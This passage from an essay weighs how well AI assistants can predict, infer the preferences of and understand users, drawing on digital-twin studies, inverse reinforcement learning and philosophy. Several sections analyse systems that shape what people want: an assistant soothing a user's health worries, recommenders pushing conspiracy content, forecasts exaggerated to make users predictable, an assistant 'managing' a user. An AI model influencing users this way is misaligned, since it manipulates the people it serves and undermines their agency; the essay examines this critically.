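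Ahn and colleagues then compared the twins with a rule that predicts each person's answer by averaging other people's answers. On a reconstruction of Twin-2K-500's accuracy test, the rule scored 75.56 out of 100 and the twins 72.65, while people answering the same questions again scored 81.63. The rule also beat the language model in the three other datasets they examined, including the one from Peng and colleagues.

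The twins' predictions still contained some information about individuals. In Peng and colleagues' study, the predictions accounted for 4.44% of the variance in people's deviations. When the researchers randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, that figure never exceeded 0.036%.

It is less clear whether the twins lacked the right information or failed to use it. In Twin-2K-500, a simple statistical model using the same personal records explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations, while the language model explained 5.28%. But the statistical model had also learned from other people's answers to the target questions, which the language model didn't have. The person-by-item signal that the language model recovered also varied with the type of question. It amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about which policies people supported,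 but 0.4% on 29 other questions, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable.

### Why some results look better than others

These findings seem hard to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues, whose best twins were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The questions probably explain part of the difference. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people also talk about when they tell their life story. Twins that received survey answers could use answers to closely related questions as well. For example, a twin predicting someone's view of sex before marriage might have their view of sex between teenagers. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study were tested on new scenarios that often had little to do with anything in their records.

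*Synthetic Personalities* supports the same conclusion. It built digital twins of 500 people from their answers to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested the twins on 183 other questions from the panel. The best reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.590. This correlation measures the same thing as Peng and colleagues' 0.197, so the metric can't explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that the test questions resembled the ones used to build the twins.

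In other cases, the metric does account for much of the difference. A correlation can compare different people on one question, as in these two studies, or different questions for one person. The second kind is usually higher, because a twin can score well by predicting which questions get high answers from everybody. For personality, Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across each participant's five traits. Twins given only demographics reached 0.73, but their average error was no smaller than that of predicting the sample's average scores for everyone. Twins given interviews and surveys reached 0.86, and their error was more than a quarter lower.

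More data about a person doesn't necessarily improve predictions about them. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether people would buy particular products at a stated price. A small language model given a person's full survey history was right 57.3% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 62.3% when the researchers replaced the history with evidence from seven relevant questions about spending and brands, plus rules for when to use it. Three other models given the full history did not clearly beat 62.3%. All of this was well below the benchmark of 85.0%, the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked twice. The test covered one task and only 30 new people, but it suggests that a long record can make the few relevant facts harder for a model to use.

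Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2% by training an open model on other participants' answers to the same survey questions, instead of only describing the person in a prompt. Such gains may not carry over to new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that an earlier team had trained on 170 social science experiments. One version explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in those experiments, but only 0.73% in 40 experiments it had not seen. The result for unseen experiments is more often the relevant one for an assistant that meets new situations every day.

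Another difference is that Ahn and colleagues scored predictions from older models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.1, while Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5. A current model might recover more than a tenth of the person-by-item signal from the same records.

### What this means for private conversations

None of these studies tested a model with access to years of someone's private conversations. The closest is *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), because its models worked from text that people had written for their own reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4 and three small open models Facebook posts by 125 users, typically about 870 words per user, and asked the models to fill in a 60-question personality test as each user would.

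Giving the models a user's posts did not consistently make their predictions more accurate than giving them no information about the user, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the error. Average accuracy also hid poor predictions for unusual people. When GPT-4 predicted openness to experience one question at a time, its average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. But for the quarter of users who were least open, GPT-4's error was about 1.1 points, and it did worse than the random draws. The models are old and the records were very short compared with a chat history, so the study provides little evidence of how well a current assistant could predict someone from years of messages.

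Such an assistant could plausibly do better than the twins. The most useful evidence in Ahn and colleagues' data was a person's earlier answer to the same question, and conversations contain something similar whenever a situation recurs. If the bookkeeper has asked for softer wording in forty emails, the assistant can reasonably predict that she will ask again. It also sees some of her behaviour as well as her descriptions of herself. Park and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use accurately predicted their later behaviour.

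The 38.8% that Ahn and colleagues count as noise includes any real changes of mind during the weeks between the two surveys. A twin working from an old questionnaire can't anticipate those changes, but an assistant that talked with her the night before might predict some of them.

However, people bring only part of their lives to an assistant. A model can learn little about how the bookkeeper treats her sister from forty emails to a difficult manager, and the results on economic games and unfamiliar scenarios give no reason to assume that it could infer the rest. It would probably predict her accurately on matters that keep coming up and do little better than guess on others. She could not tell from an average accuracy score whether a given reply was shaped by an accurate prediction or something close to a guess.

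This evidence does not support arguments that assume a complete model of a person. Arguments about narrower predictions are better supported, particularly where someone makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. The reviewer who flags replies for pressuring users answers nearly the same question each time, so a system with access to several thousand of his verdicts might predict his next one well. None of these studies measured how predictable reviewers are.

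## Why predicting behaviour does not settle what a person wants

Even the best digital twins miss a lot, but suppose an AI system could predict someone perfectly. In another invented case, a woman buys cigarettes every morning on her way to work and tells her assistant every evening that she wants to quit. The assistant can predict which shop she will use tomorrow and what she will say that night. It could remind her that the shop closes early on Sunday, or suggest a walk to work that avoids it. It can't determine from its predictions alone which of these would help her.

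A smoker says she wants to quit but keeps smoking. Her *stated preference* is to quit, while her *revealed preference*, what her choices suggest she wants, is to smoke. Her *reflective preference* is what she would want after informed reflection, and it could agree with either. A perfect predictor could forecast what she would say after an hour with a doctor, or after a week with a sister who enjoys smoking. If the two answers differed, treating one of them as her reflective preference would require a reason beyond the forecasts.

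### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to act to get a high total score. The inverse method starts from the actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

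To infer what a person wants from what she does, an AI system needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. A common one is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If a smoker who is trying to quit buys cigarettes on 95 days out of 100, this rule implies that buying is worth ln(95/5), or about 2.9 units, more to her than not buying. Under the rule, every relapse is further evidence that she wants to smoke. The rule fails here because it treats mistakes as random, while she may be making the same mistake every morning.

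Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without knowing how rational she is. They assumed that the observer knew her *policy* π, which is what she would do in every situation, and so could predict all her behaviour. They modelled the policy as p(R) = π, where R is a reward function and p is a *planner* that turns rewards into actions and contains all her reasoning and biases. The observer has to recover p and R from π.

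Many pairs fit. The table gives four for the smoker, with invented scores.

| Score for buying | Score for not buying | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Takes the option with the higher score | Buys |
| −3 | −1 | Takes the option with the lower score | Buys |
| 0 | 0 | Buys whatever the scores are | Buys |
| −3 | −1 | Aims for the higher score but gives in to cravings | Buys |

In the first row she wants to smoke and acts rationally. In the second she wants to quit and is perfectly irrational, always doing what she likes least. Both rows always predict the same actions, because reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves every action unchanged: (−p)(−R) = p(R). Her evening remarks don't show which row is correct either, since speaking is also behaviour. To please her family, a contented smoker might say she wants to quit.

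Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An assistant that infers what a person wants from her behaviour alone could therefore serve her badly. Whatever it does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible outcome, at least half the worst possible.

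### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the second row, even though nobody would seriously believe it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that reproduces the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, which sets a minimum length. Some absurd pairs barely exceed this minimum. One gives her no preferences and a planner that lists what she does. Another scores whatever she does as 1 and everything else as 0, which makes her perfectly rational by definition. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is almost as simple as the original.

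A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify the smoker's biases. Psychologists have found, for example, that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong that effect is in a particular person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify how much a craving distorts the smoker's choice at eight in the morning and how much after lunch.

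The claim about realistic pairs is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that known biases are complex and that people have long tried and failed to find a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair was the shortest.

### The assumptions people share

Beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake would help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. An observer might assume that what the smoker says when calm is better evidence of what she wants than what she does during a craving, and that people don't systematically defeat their own aims. These assumptions favour the fourth row. Somebody who thinks most adults smoke because they find the pleasure worth the risk would favour the first, and the smoker's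 behaviour could not settle the disagreement.

People infer what others want from their behaviour every day, and often agree about the results. A friend who sees a woman smoking after her third attempt to stop will not wonder whether she is perfectly irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. A language model trained on what people write about one another has probably absorbed many of the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore leaves open the possibility that machines can find out what people want, but the machines would need assumptions as well as observations of behaviour, and whoever supplies those assumptions is making a value judgement.

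Shared assumptions also have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other research in which question order changed what people said about their own values.

Looking inside a person's head could help show what she wants, but only if the observer knew what the parts of her brain represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win the money and believe her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that his cards are better. An observer could tell which she wanted by seeing whether her brain calculated from the cards or from his manner, but would first have to know which part of her brain represented the cards. Even perfect predictions of her behaviour would not reveal that.

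The same problem arises with the reviewer who passed the sympathetic paragraph. He may have considered it acceptable, or he may have missed that it keeps people in their jobs. His verdicts alone don't show which, even if a system can predict them perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect prediction for the sake of argument, but a partial model has the same problem and also makes errors.

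### Preferences that form and change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, rather than having a fixed reward function, as the argument so far has assumed of the smoker. A preference is therefore evidence of what matters to someone and should not itself be the target of an AI system. The bookkeeper, for example, may have no view on whether to leave in March or June until the assistant asks for a date. She then thinks about the money and about the colleague who would have to cover for her, and chooses June. If the assistant had asked about her career plans instead, she might have chosen March. A perfect predictor could forecast her answer in each case without finding a preference she held before the question.

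*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different lengths of time, so it is unclear which should have authority. It also points out that testing only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that changes what they want until they agree with it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem mathematically. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction. If the assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about health because that works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up satisfied with her diet, but this outcome would have horrified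 her when she made the first request.

In the formal version, a person's cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. A designer therefore has to choose which state does the scoring. One option is to score each step by the person's state at that moment:

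U_RT = Σ R_θ(t)(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the system's action, θ(t) is the person's state, and the sum runs over all the steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective. They illustrate its danger with the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 because the original Bob evaluates it, and each later one scores +100 because by then he is a believer. After three exposures the total is +100, and over any period longer than two steps the best-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

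The designer could score everything by Bob's initial preferences, which would protect him here. But if he starts as a believer, the system will act to keep him one. A therapy chatbot built this way might reinforce a client's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them when training began, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found problems with all of them. Some encouraged influence that people would probably object to, while others were so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing. The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is legitimate, because the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, and intuitions about the case would then reverse. This difficulty remains even if the assistant can foresee every change in the smoker. It may know that she will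 be equally glad whether it helps her quit or talks her out of worrying. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

Armstrong and Mindermann proposed that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. But there is no natural baseline for measuring the damage, so a system that merely fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They acknowledge that their formalism does not include a concept of self-determination.

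Innerarity (2023) argues in *Predicting the past* that people can question the preferences others ascribe to them, and that relying on data about past behaviour gives this ability too little weight. An ideal predictor would also foresee the questioning, so his objection applies mainly to real systems. For example, an assistant that has years of a smoker's purchase records, but no record of a successful attempt to quit, has little basis for predicting the first success.

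### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system can also influence the behaviour it is trying to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges him a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes loan applicants who change their finances to get a better score, which makes the score less reliable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes that doctors sometimes want a forecast to be wrong, because they predict an illness in order to prevent it.

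Ordinary machine learning measures a model's average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with *performative risk*, the model's average error on the population as it behaves once the model is in use:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In this formula θ stands for the model's settings, not a person's state of mind. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using the model, Z is one case drawn from it, ℓ is the size of the model's error on that case, and E means the average.

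Suppose an assistant predicts whether people who are unhappy at work will give notice now or wait a month, and puts the option it predicts at the top of the list. The figures in the table are invented. If the assistant showed the options in random order, 60% of these people would give notice now.

| Forecast, listed first | Give notice | Wait | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives notice | 75% | 25% | 0.25 |
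| Everyone waits | 45% | 55% | 0.45 |

The error ℓ is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one, so the performative risk is the share of people whom the forecast gets wrong. When an assistant forecasts that people will wait, most of them do, although most would have given notice if the order had been random. Its developers can't discover the problem by retraining it on the new records, because a forecast of giving notice would have been wrong for 55% of them. The retrained assistant therefore still forecasts that people will wait. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

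Here the stable forecast of waiting has nearly twice the risk of the alternative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily far from the best one. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model close to the best one when the error measure is mathematically well behaved and small changes to the model affect people only slightly. The all-or-nothing forecast in the table does not meet those conditions.

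Minimising performative risk creates a different problem, because a system can reduce its errors by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the mathematics with a biased coin, and the same equations can describe a worker who has a 70% chance of resigning if nobody influences her. Suppose her chance rises by one percentage point for every ten points by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is then correct, because it raises her chance to 72.2%. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 against 0.2006), even though it raises her chance to only 72.5%. Exaggerating the forecast adds a little error, but it removes more by moving her chance further from 50%, where her decision is hardest to predict.

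The effect in that example is tiny, and it occurs only if the forecast reaches her, for example through the order of a list or the tone of a reply. But once an assistant uses its forecasts, a record of correct ones may partly reflect what its users wanted and partly how it presented the options. Today's partial models are already accurate enough for this to happen, since the assistant in the table had no information about any individual.

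### Telling people what they will do

Some philosophers have argued that a forecast of a free choice must fail if the person learns about it. The British brain scientist MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagined a scientist who can read someone's brain and calculate what she is about to decide. If he shows her a description of her breathing, reading it may change her breathing, but he can allow for that in advance. He can't do the same for the part of her brain that will store her belief in the description. If he describes that part as it is before she reads the description, believing it will make it out of date, and if he describes that part as it will be once she believes it, the description isn't yet accurate when she reads it.

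MacKay concluded that the description may be valid for the scientist while he keeps it to himself, but that she would be wrong to believe it. She can correctly believe that she has a decision to make and that it won't be made unless she makes it. MacKay did not claim that her brain breaks any physical law.

A listener at MacKay's talk objected that a scientist predicting someone's choice could also calculate how the person would react to what they were told. If a man chooses breakfast out of stubbornness, the scientist could write down "prunes" as the real forecast and tell him "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist could not then claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that showing him the real forecast would invalidate it. That answer works for a stubborn man, but many people would eat prunes even after being told they would, so MacKay's argument about a detailed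 description of a brain does not rule out every announced forecast of a choice.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, focused on the *contrapredictive* chooser, whom he defined as someone who values proving a prediction wrong more than any difference between her options. If her options are worth between 3 and 8 to her and proving the prediction wrong adds 10, she will always take an option that was not predicted, because even the worst one is then worth 13, while the predicted one is worth at most 8. Scriven also assumed that she knows everything the predictor knows and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

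Suppose that information implies, correctly, that she will stay in her job. She works this out and resigns, which contradicts the assumption that the prediction was correct. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. This holds even if the predictor announces nothing, since she can work out the forecast herself. Scriven thought this made his result stronger than the familiar point that announcing a forecast can spoil it: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

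Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, including her attempt to reconstruct his forecast, while she has to calculate his forecast, including his attempt to anticipate her. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other spends. If he takes five hours, she needs six, and then he needs seven, so they can't both have enough time. He can predict her correctly if he finishes and she does not, but he can only guess if she finishes and he does not.

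Lewis and Richardson called Scriven's assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it. They allowed that for any given predictor there could be a chooser who defeats him, but not that one chooser could defeat every possible predictor. The proof still fails if the chooser has unlimited time, because a predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever finish.

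Their reply doesn't address the simpler case, in which the predictor announces an exact forecast. The chooser then doesn't have to calculate it and can just do something else. If she hears the forecast in time, is free to do otherwise and is determined to prove it wrong, even a system with a complete model of her can't always announce what she will do and be right. This limits what the system can truthfully tell her, but it doesn't show that a complete model is impossible. The system could tell her that she will stay while correctly predicting, in private, that she will leave. If it keeps its forecast to itself and she can't reconstruct it, neither MacKay nor Scriven gives any reason why the forecast should be wrong.

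Most people are not determined to defy every forecast, and some forecasts stay accurate after the person hears them because the person doesn't mind them. Scriven's examples are a compulsive person and a rational, benevolent one. But even today's guesses can influence the people who hear them. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper that she probably won't send her letter tonight, she may send it out of annoyance, or take the forecast as permission to wait. A developer who judges the assistant only by its accuracy would then have a reason to hide forecasts that users might defy and show those they are likely to follow.

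## How understanding a person differs from predicting one

A friend who understands why the bookkeeper wants to leave might still wrongly expect her to send her letter tonight. An assistant might correctly forecast that she will wait until Thursday without any idea why. Neither has a complete model of her, so the difference between predicting and understanding already matters for today's partial models.

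According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers hold that someone who understands a thing can work out how a change in one part would affect the others, as a mechanic can with an engine she has never seen. The friend could probably say whether the bookkeeper would stay if her manager left, or if her sister lent her two months' rent. An assistant could not answer either question if it had learned only that people who ask for three softer drafts seldom send a fourth. But a person, unlike an engine, has a point of view, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding a person takes more than this ability.

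### Applying a theory or thinking the same thoughts

*Theory-theory* is the view that people understand one another by applying a theory of how minds work. The theory includes principles such as "people avoid what they fear", and most people use it without being able to state it. Heal (1994) explains in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* that to have such a *tacit* theory, a person must have a separate element for each principle, which operates whenever she draws a conclusion from that principle. If she lost the element for the principle about fear, for example, she would stop expecting nervous flyers to take the train and frightened employees to put off difficult conversations, but her other expectations would stay the same.

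On this view, the assistant would understand the bookkeeper if it had an organised theory of this kind and enough facts about her. A purely statistical model may lack that organisation. It might have learned, as separate facts, that frightened employees delay their letters and that nervous flyers take trains. It would then have no basis for predicting an unfamiliar effect of fear.

Defenders of *simulation theory* think people use their own minds as models of other people's. The friend imagines having the bookkeeper's savings and manager, decides what she would do in that situation, and expects the bookkeeper to reach the same decision.

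Heal argues that predicting people by experimenting on a spare mind may not be a real alternative to theory-theory. She imagines someone who has a spare heart to experiment on. To find out how another person's heart will respond to climbing three flights of stairs, he puts the spare one under the same strain and observes the result. Each feature of the spare heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, affects his answers just as a principle in a theory of hearts would, so by the definition of a tacit theory, he has one. The same reasoning applies to a spare mind. An AI system that consulted a person's digital twin could therefore count as having a tacit theory of her, provided that separate elements of the twin shaped its answers as her beliefs and desires shape hers.

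Heal (2009), in *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, separates this hypothesis about mechanisms from a claim about people's abilities, which she thinks philosophers can defend without experiments. The claim, *co-cognition*, is that the ability to think about someone's thoughts extends the ability to think about the subject of those thoughts. A theory theorist can treat knowledge of bank rates as separate from knowledge of what people think about bank rates. Heal thinks nobody could know what people think about bank rates without using their own knowledge of bank rates.

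Suppose the bookkeeper learns that she can claim payment for 11 days of unused leave. To work out what she will conclude, her friend has to think about leave, rent and dates. The money would cover the rent, so she would not have to wait for payday, but she would have to ask her manager for it. Heal accepts that people also know general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she doubts that anyone has a theory that could derive this particular conclusion from these beliefs, because so much depends on background knowledge. AI researchers have long struggled to state rules for which background facts matter, yet theory theorists have to suppose that small children already know such rules tacitly. Heal offers this as a reason to take her view seriously, not as proof of it.

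Co-cognition is a weaker objection to language models than to simpler predictors. A rule that averages other people's answers, like the one that beat the digital twins in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, involves no reasoning about leave or rent. A language model uses the same network to answer questions about employment and to predict what the bookkeeper will think of the answers. If its processing of those questions counts as thinking, it may have the ability Heal describes. Heal also limits her claim to how ordinary people think about one another, and leaves open whether there could be another way to do so.

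Thinking through someone's situation works best when that person reasons well. If the bookkeeper is too tired to notice that her leave would cover the rent, her friend will work out what she ought to conclude rather than what she will conclude. *Rethinking Co-cognition*, a reply to Heal, dismisses arguments over whether a given process counts as simulation as pointless. For an assistant, the more useful question is whether it can follow the bookkeeper's reasoning, including her mistakes.

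### Understanding within a conversation

Theory theorists and simulation theorists both tend to picture one person observing another and working out what is in her head. Shaun Gallagher, Hanne De Jaegher and other defenders of *second-person accounts* object that people rarely understand each other this way. Instead, people talk, interrupt each other and start again when they see the other's face fall, and each affects what the other does next.

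For example, the bookkeeper may have no settled explanation for wanting softer wording until her friend says the letter sounds like an apology. She replies that she feels guilty about the colleague who will have to do her work, and that becomes her reason for giving longer notice. A complete model could have predicted the whole exchange, but she and her friend reached the reason by talking.

By this standard, a digital twin that a company consults without her knowledge does not understand her, however accurate its answers. A chat assistant is better placed to understand her because she can contradict it. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, an AI agent that suggests contacts to students on an online master's course at Georgia Tech and has served over 11,000 users. If a student writes that he works in Atlanta but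 was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as his current location. If he objects, the system in their new design traces the mistake to the step that extracted the location, corrects its record and explains what went wrong.

That is a modest mutual adjustment, and it depends on the student noticing the error. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that conversation relies on *common ground*, the speakers' shared understanding of the world, and that language models have no stable representation of it. The claim is sweeping, since assistants with saved memories do keep a record of earlier exchanges, but a record that only the assistant can consult is not common ground. If the assistant inferred that the bookkeeper is short of money and never mentioned it, she can't treat that as shared knowledge.

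### Grasping reasons as reasons

Long before chat assistants existed, historians and sociologists argued about understanding people, in a debate often known by the German word for understanding, *Verstehen*. Members of the *Verstehen* tradition hold that seeing a person's situation from her own point of view has a special value, and that nobody can do this with a rock or a planet. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey thought we understand an episode in someone's life only by seeing its role in realising what she values most. R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher and historian, thought historians should rethink the thoughts of the people they study.

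The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the Verstehen view with a psychologist who accurately maps how all of Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another. On this view, the psychologist would still not understand how the world looked to Lincoln. If that is right, even a complete model of someone could leave out their point of view.

The sociologist Max Weber gave prediction a larger role. Anyone can see that a man is chopping wood, but to understand why, an observer has to know whether he is earning a wage, stocking his own fire or working off a bad mood. Weber wanted explanations both to make sense of an action and to fit what people regularly do. By his standard, "she fears confrontation" is only a plausible story until the assistant checks it against how the bookkeeper behaves elsewhere. The pattern about people who ask for three drafts may be reliable,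 but it also falls short because it doesn't supply a motive.

The contemporary philosopher Karsten Stueber distinguishes between seeing from someone's face that she is angry and re-enacting the reasoning behind what she did. He thinks people need re-enactment because a thought counts as a reason only in relation to the person's other beliefs and aims. Stephen Grimm goes further. Morales's *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* summarises his view that understanding people involves both grasping a structure of causes and "understanding-as-taking-to-be-good". On one reading, the friend has to see something good in what the bookkeeper is trying to do.

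The bookkeeper's lack of sleep may cause her to put off the letter, but she would not offer it as a reason for waiting. She does think her colleague's workload counts in favour of waiting. O'Brien argues in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding* that one kind of understanding requires evaluating the reasons people act on. To understand the bookkeeper in this sense, the assistant would have to judge how good her reason is. It might find, for instance, that concern for her colleague supports a longer notice period but not another year in the job.

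The same distinction applies to the reviewer who checks for pressure on users. A system that only correlated his verdicts with particular phrases would learn to avoid those phrases, while one that understood why he objected to "are you sure?" could recognise that the sympathetic paragraph he had approved is open to the same objection, and tell him so.

Some critics of the Verstehen tradition, influenced by natural science, object that people easily project their own concerns onto others, as a friend who once resigned in a rage might do with the bookkeeper. They add that reliving an experience does not explain it. Critical theorists argue that a person's own perspective can hide what drives her behaviour. The bookkeeper may blame her timidity when the real obstacle is that the practice pays too little for anyone there to save, and an outsider with payroll data could see this better than she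 can. Hans-Georg Gadamer held that people can never fully leave their own outlook behind, so the best they can do is bring it together with the other person's.

Grimm himself does not completely separate the two kinds of understanding. In *Why Study History?* (2016), he concludes that historical and scientific understanding are very similar, since both involve grasping how things depend on one another. If he is right, a model of what causes someone's behaviour already provides a good part of what is needed to understand her.

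### Participant and objective attitudes

The accounts so far concern what one person knows about another, whereas P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* concerns how people regard each other. It starts from how much people care about the intentions behind what others do to them. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*. They depend on expecting some goodwill from other people, and someone who deals with another person on those terms takes the *participant attitude*.

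Excuses can affect these reactions in two ways. Some, such as "He didn't know" and "he was pushed", show that a particular injury should not be resented, but people still expect goodwill from the man who caused it. Others, such as "He's only a child" and "that's purely compulsive behaviour", suggest that the usual expectations don't apply to him. People then tend towards the *objective attitude*, seeing him as a case for treatment or social policy, someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

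The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or the love that two adults feel for each other. Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude can fight or negotiate with a person, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. The two attitudes are deeply opposed, but they don't completely exclude each other. Parents, for example, have to combine them, and rely less on the objective attitude as a child grows up.

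People can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, whether to escape the strains of involvement, to decide on a policy or out of curiosity. They then focus on "how he works", though Strawson thinks nobody can do this for long. A user model is largely an account of how someone works, and an assistant can use it without tiring. But it can also use the model to help the person reason. If it tells the bookkeeper about her unused leave so that she can consider the money, it treats her as someone capable of weighing reasons. If it mentions the leave because it predicts this will delay her letter, it is managing her, even if it uses the same true sentence.

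Strawson's argument also shows why better prediction need not lead to an objective attitude. He was responding to the worry that nobody would deserve blame if *determinism*, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything people do, were true. He thought that people are too committed to ordinary relationships to give them up for a theory. They take the objective attitude for reasons such as that someone is very ill or that they need a rest from him, not because they have concluded that earlier causes fixed his behaviour. Similarly, the bookkeeper's friend may know exactly how she will apologise for being late and still accept the apology. Even a complete model of her would not by itself be a reason to stop treating her as someone to reason with.

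Strawson was writing about human beings, and an assistant may have no attitudes at all. If so, it can't resent the bookkeeper, forgive her, or regard her with cold detachment. Only the way it treats her can resemble these attitudes.

Martin Buber drew a related contrast in *I and Thou* (1923). In an *I-It* relation, a person experiences or uses something as a collection of qualities, while in an *I-Thou* relation she addresses another as a whole being. A user profile is a list of qualities, so on Buber's view no amount of detail would make it an encounter with the bookkeeper. Emmanuel Levinas was even more suspicious of attempts to comprehend another person.

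Stanley Cavell argued in *Knowing and Acknowledging* that it is not enough to be certain that someone is suffering, because suffering calls for a response. A person who fails to respond may know everything relevant but be callous or afraid. The assistant could store the accurate note "dreads her manager" and use it only to choose softer adjectives. It would come closer to acknowledging the user's dread if it asked whether she wants to talk about what might happen when she hands in the letter.

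### The case for the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's work suggests that an assistant with a good enough user model already does what people do to understand each other. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent. An observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its needs, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this with each other, dogs and chess programs. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that anything really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour.

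If he is right, the bookkeeper's fear of confrontation is a pattern in what she does and would do in various circumstances, not a hidden object that her friend can perceive and the assistant can only guess at. An assistant that attributes the fear to her and uses it to predict her correctly across many situations has found the same pattern her friend has.

Human understanding may also be statistical. Children watch people for years before they can explain anyone's behaviour, and the friend's sense of the bookkeeper comes from hundreds of remembered conversations. The friend's feeling of insight is weak evidence that she has anything more. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off or how pedals move a bicycle when they don't, and they could be just as overconfident about their friends. A defender of Dennett can add that the assistant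 can discuss reasons, revise its guesses and ask tactful questions. If it does all this as well as the friend, anyone who still denies that it understands has to explain what understanding would add.

Alan Turing similarly proposed in 1950 that machines be judged by their conversation, and Dennett defended his test. When critics wanted evidence of inner states, Turing replied that nobody can inspect other people's either. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects that people judge one another on more than behaviour. When someone says she is in pain, others also know that she has a nervous system, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which she learned what pain is. He also cites the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which could hold a perfect conversation without reasoning, by looking up every reply in a vast table.

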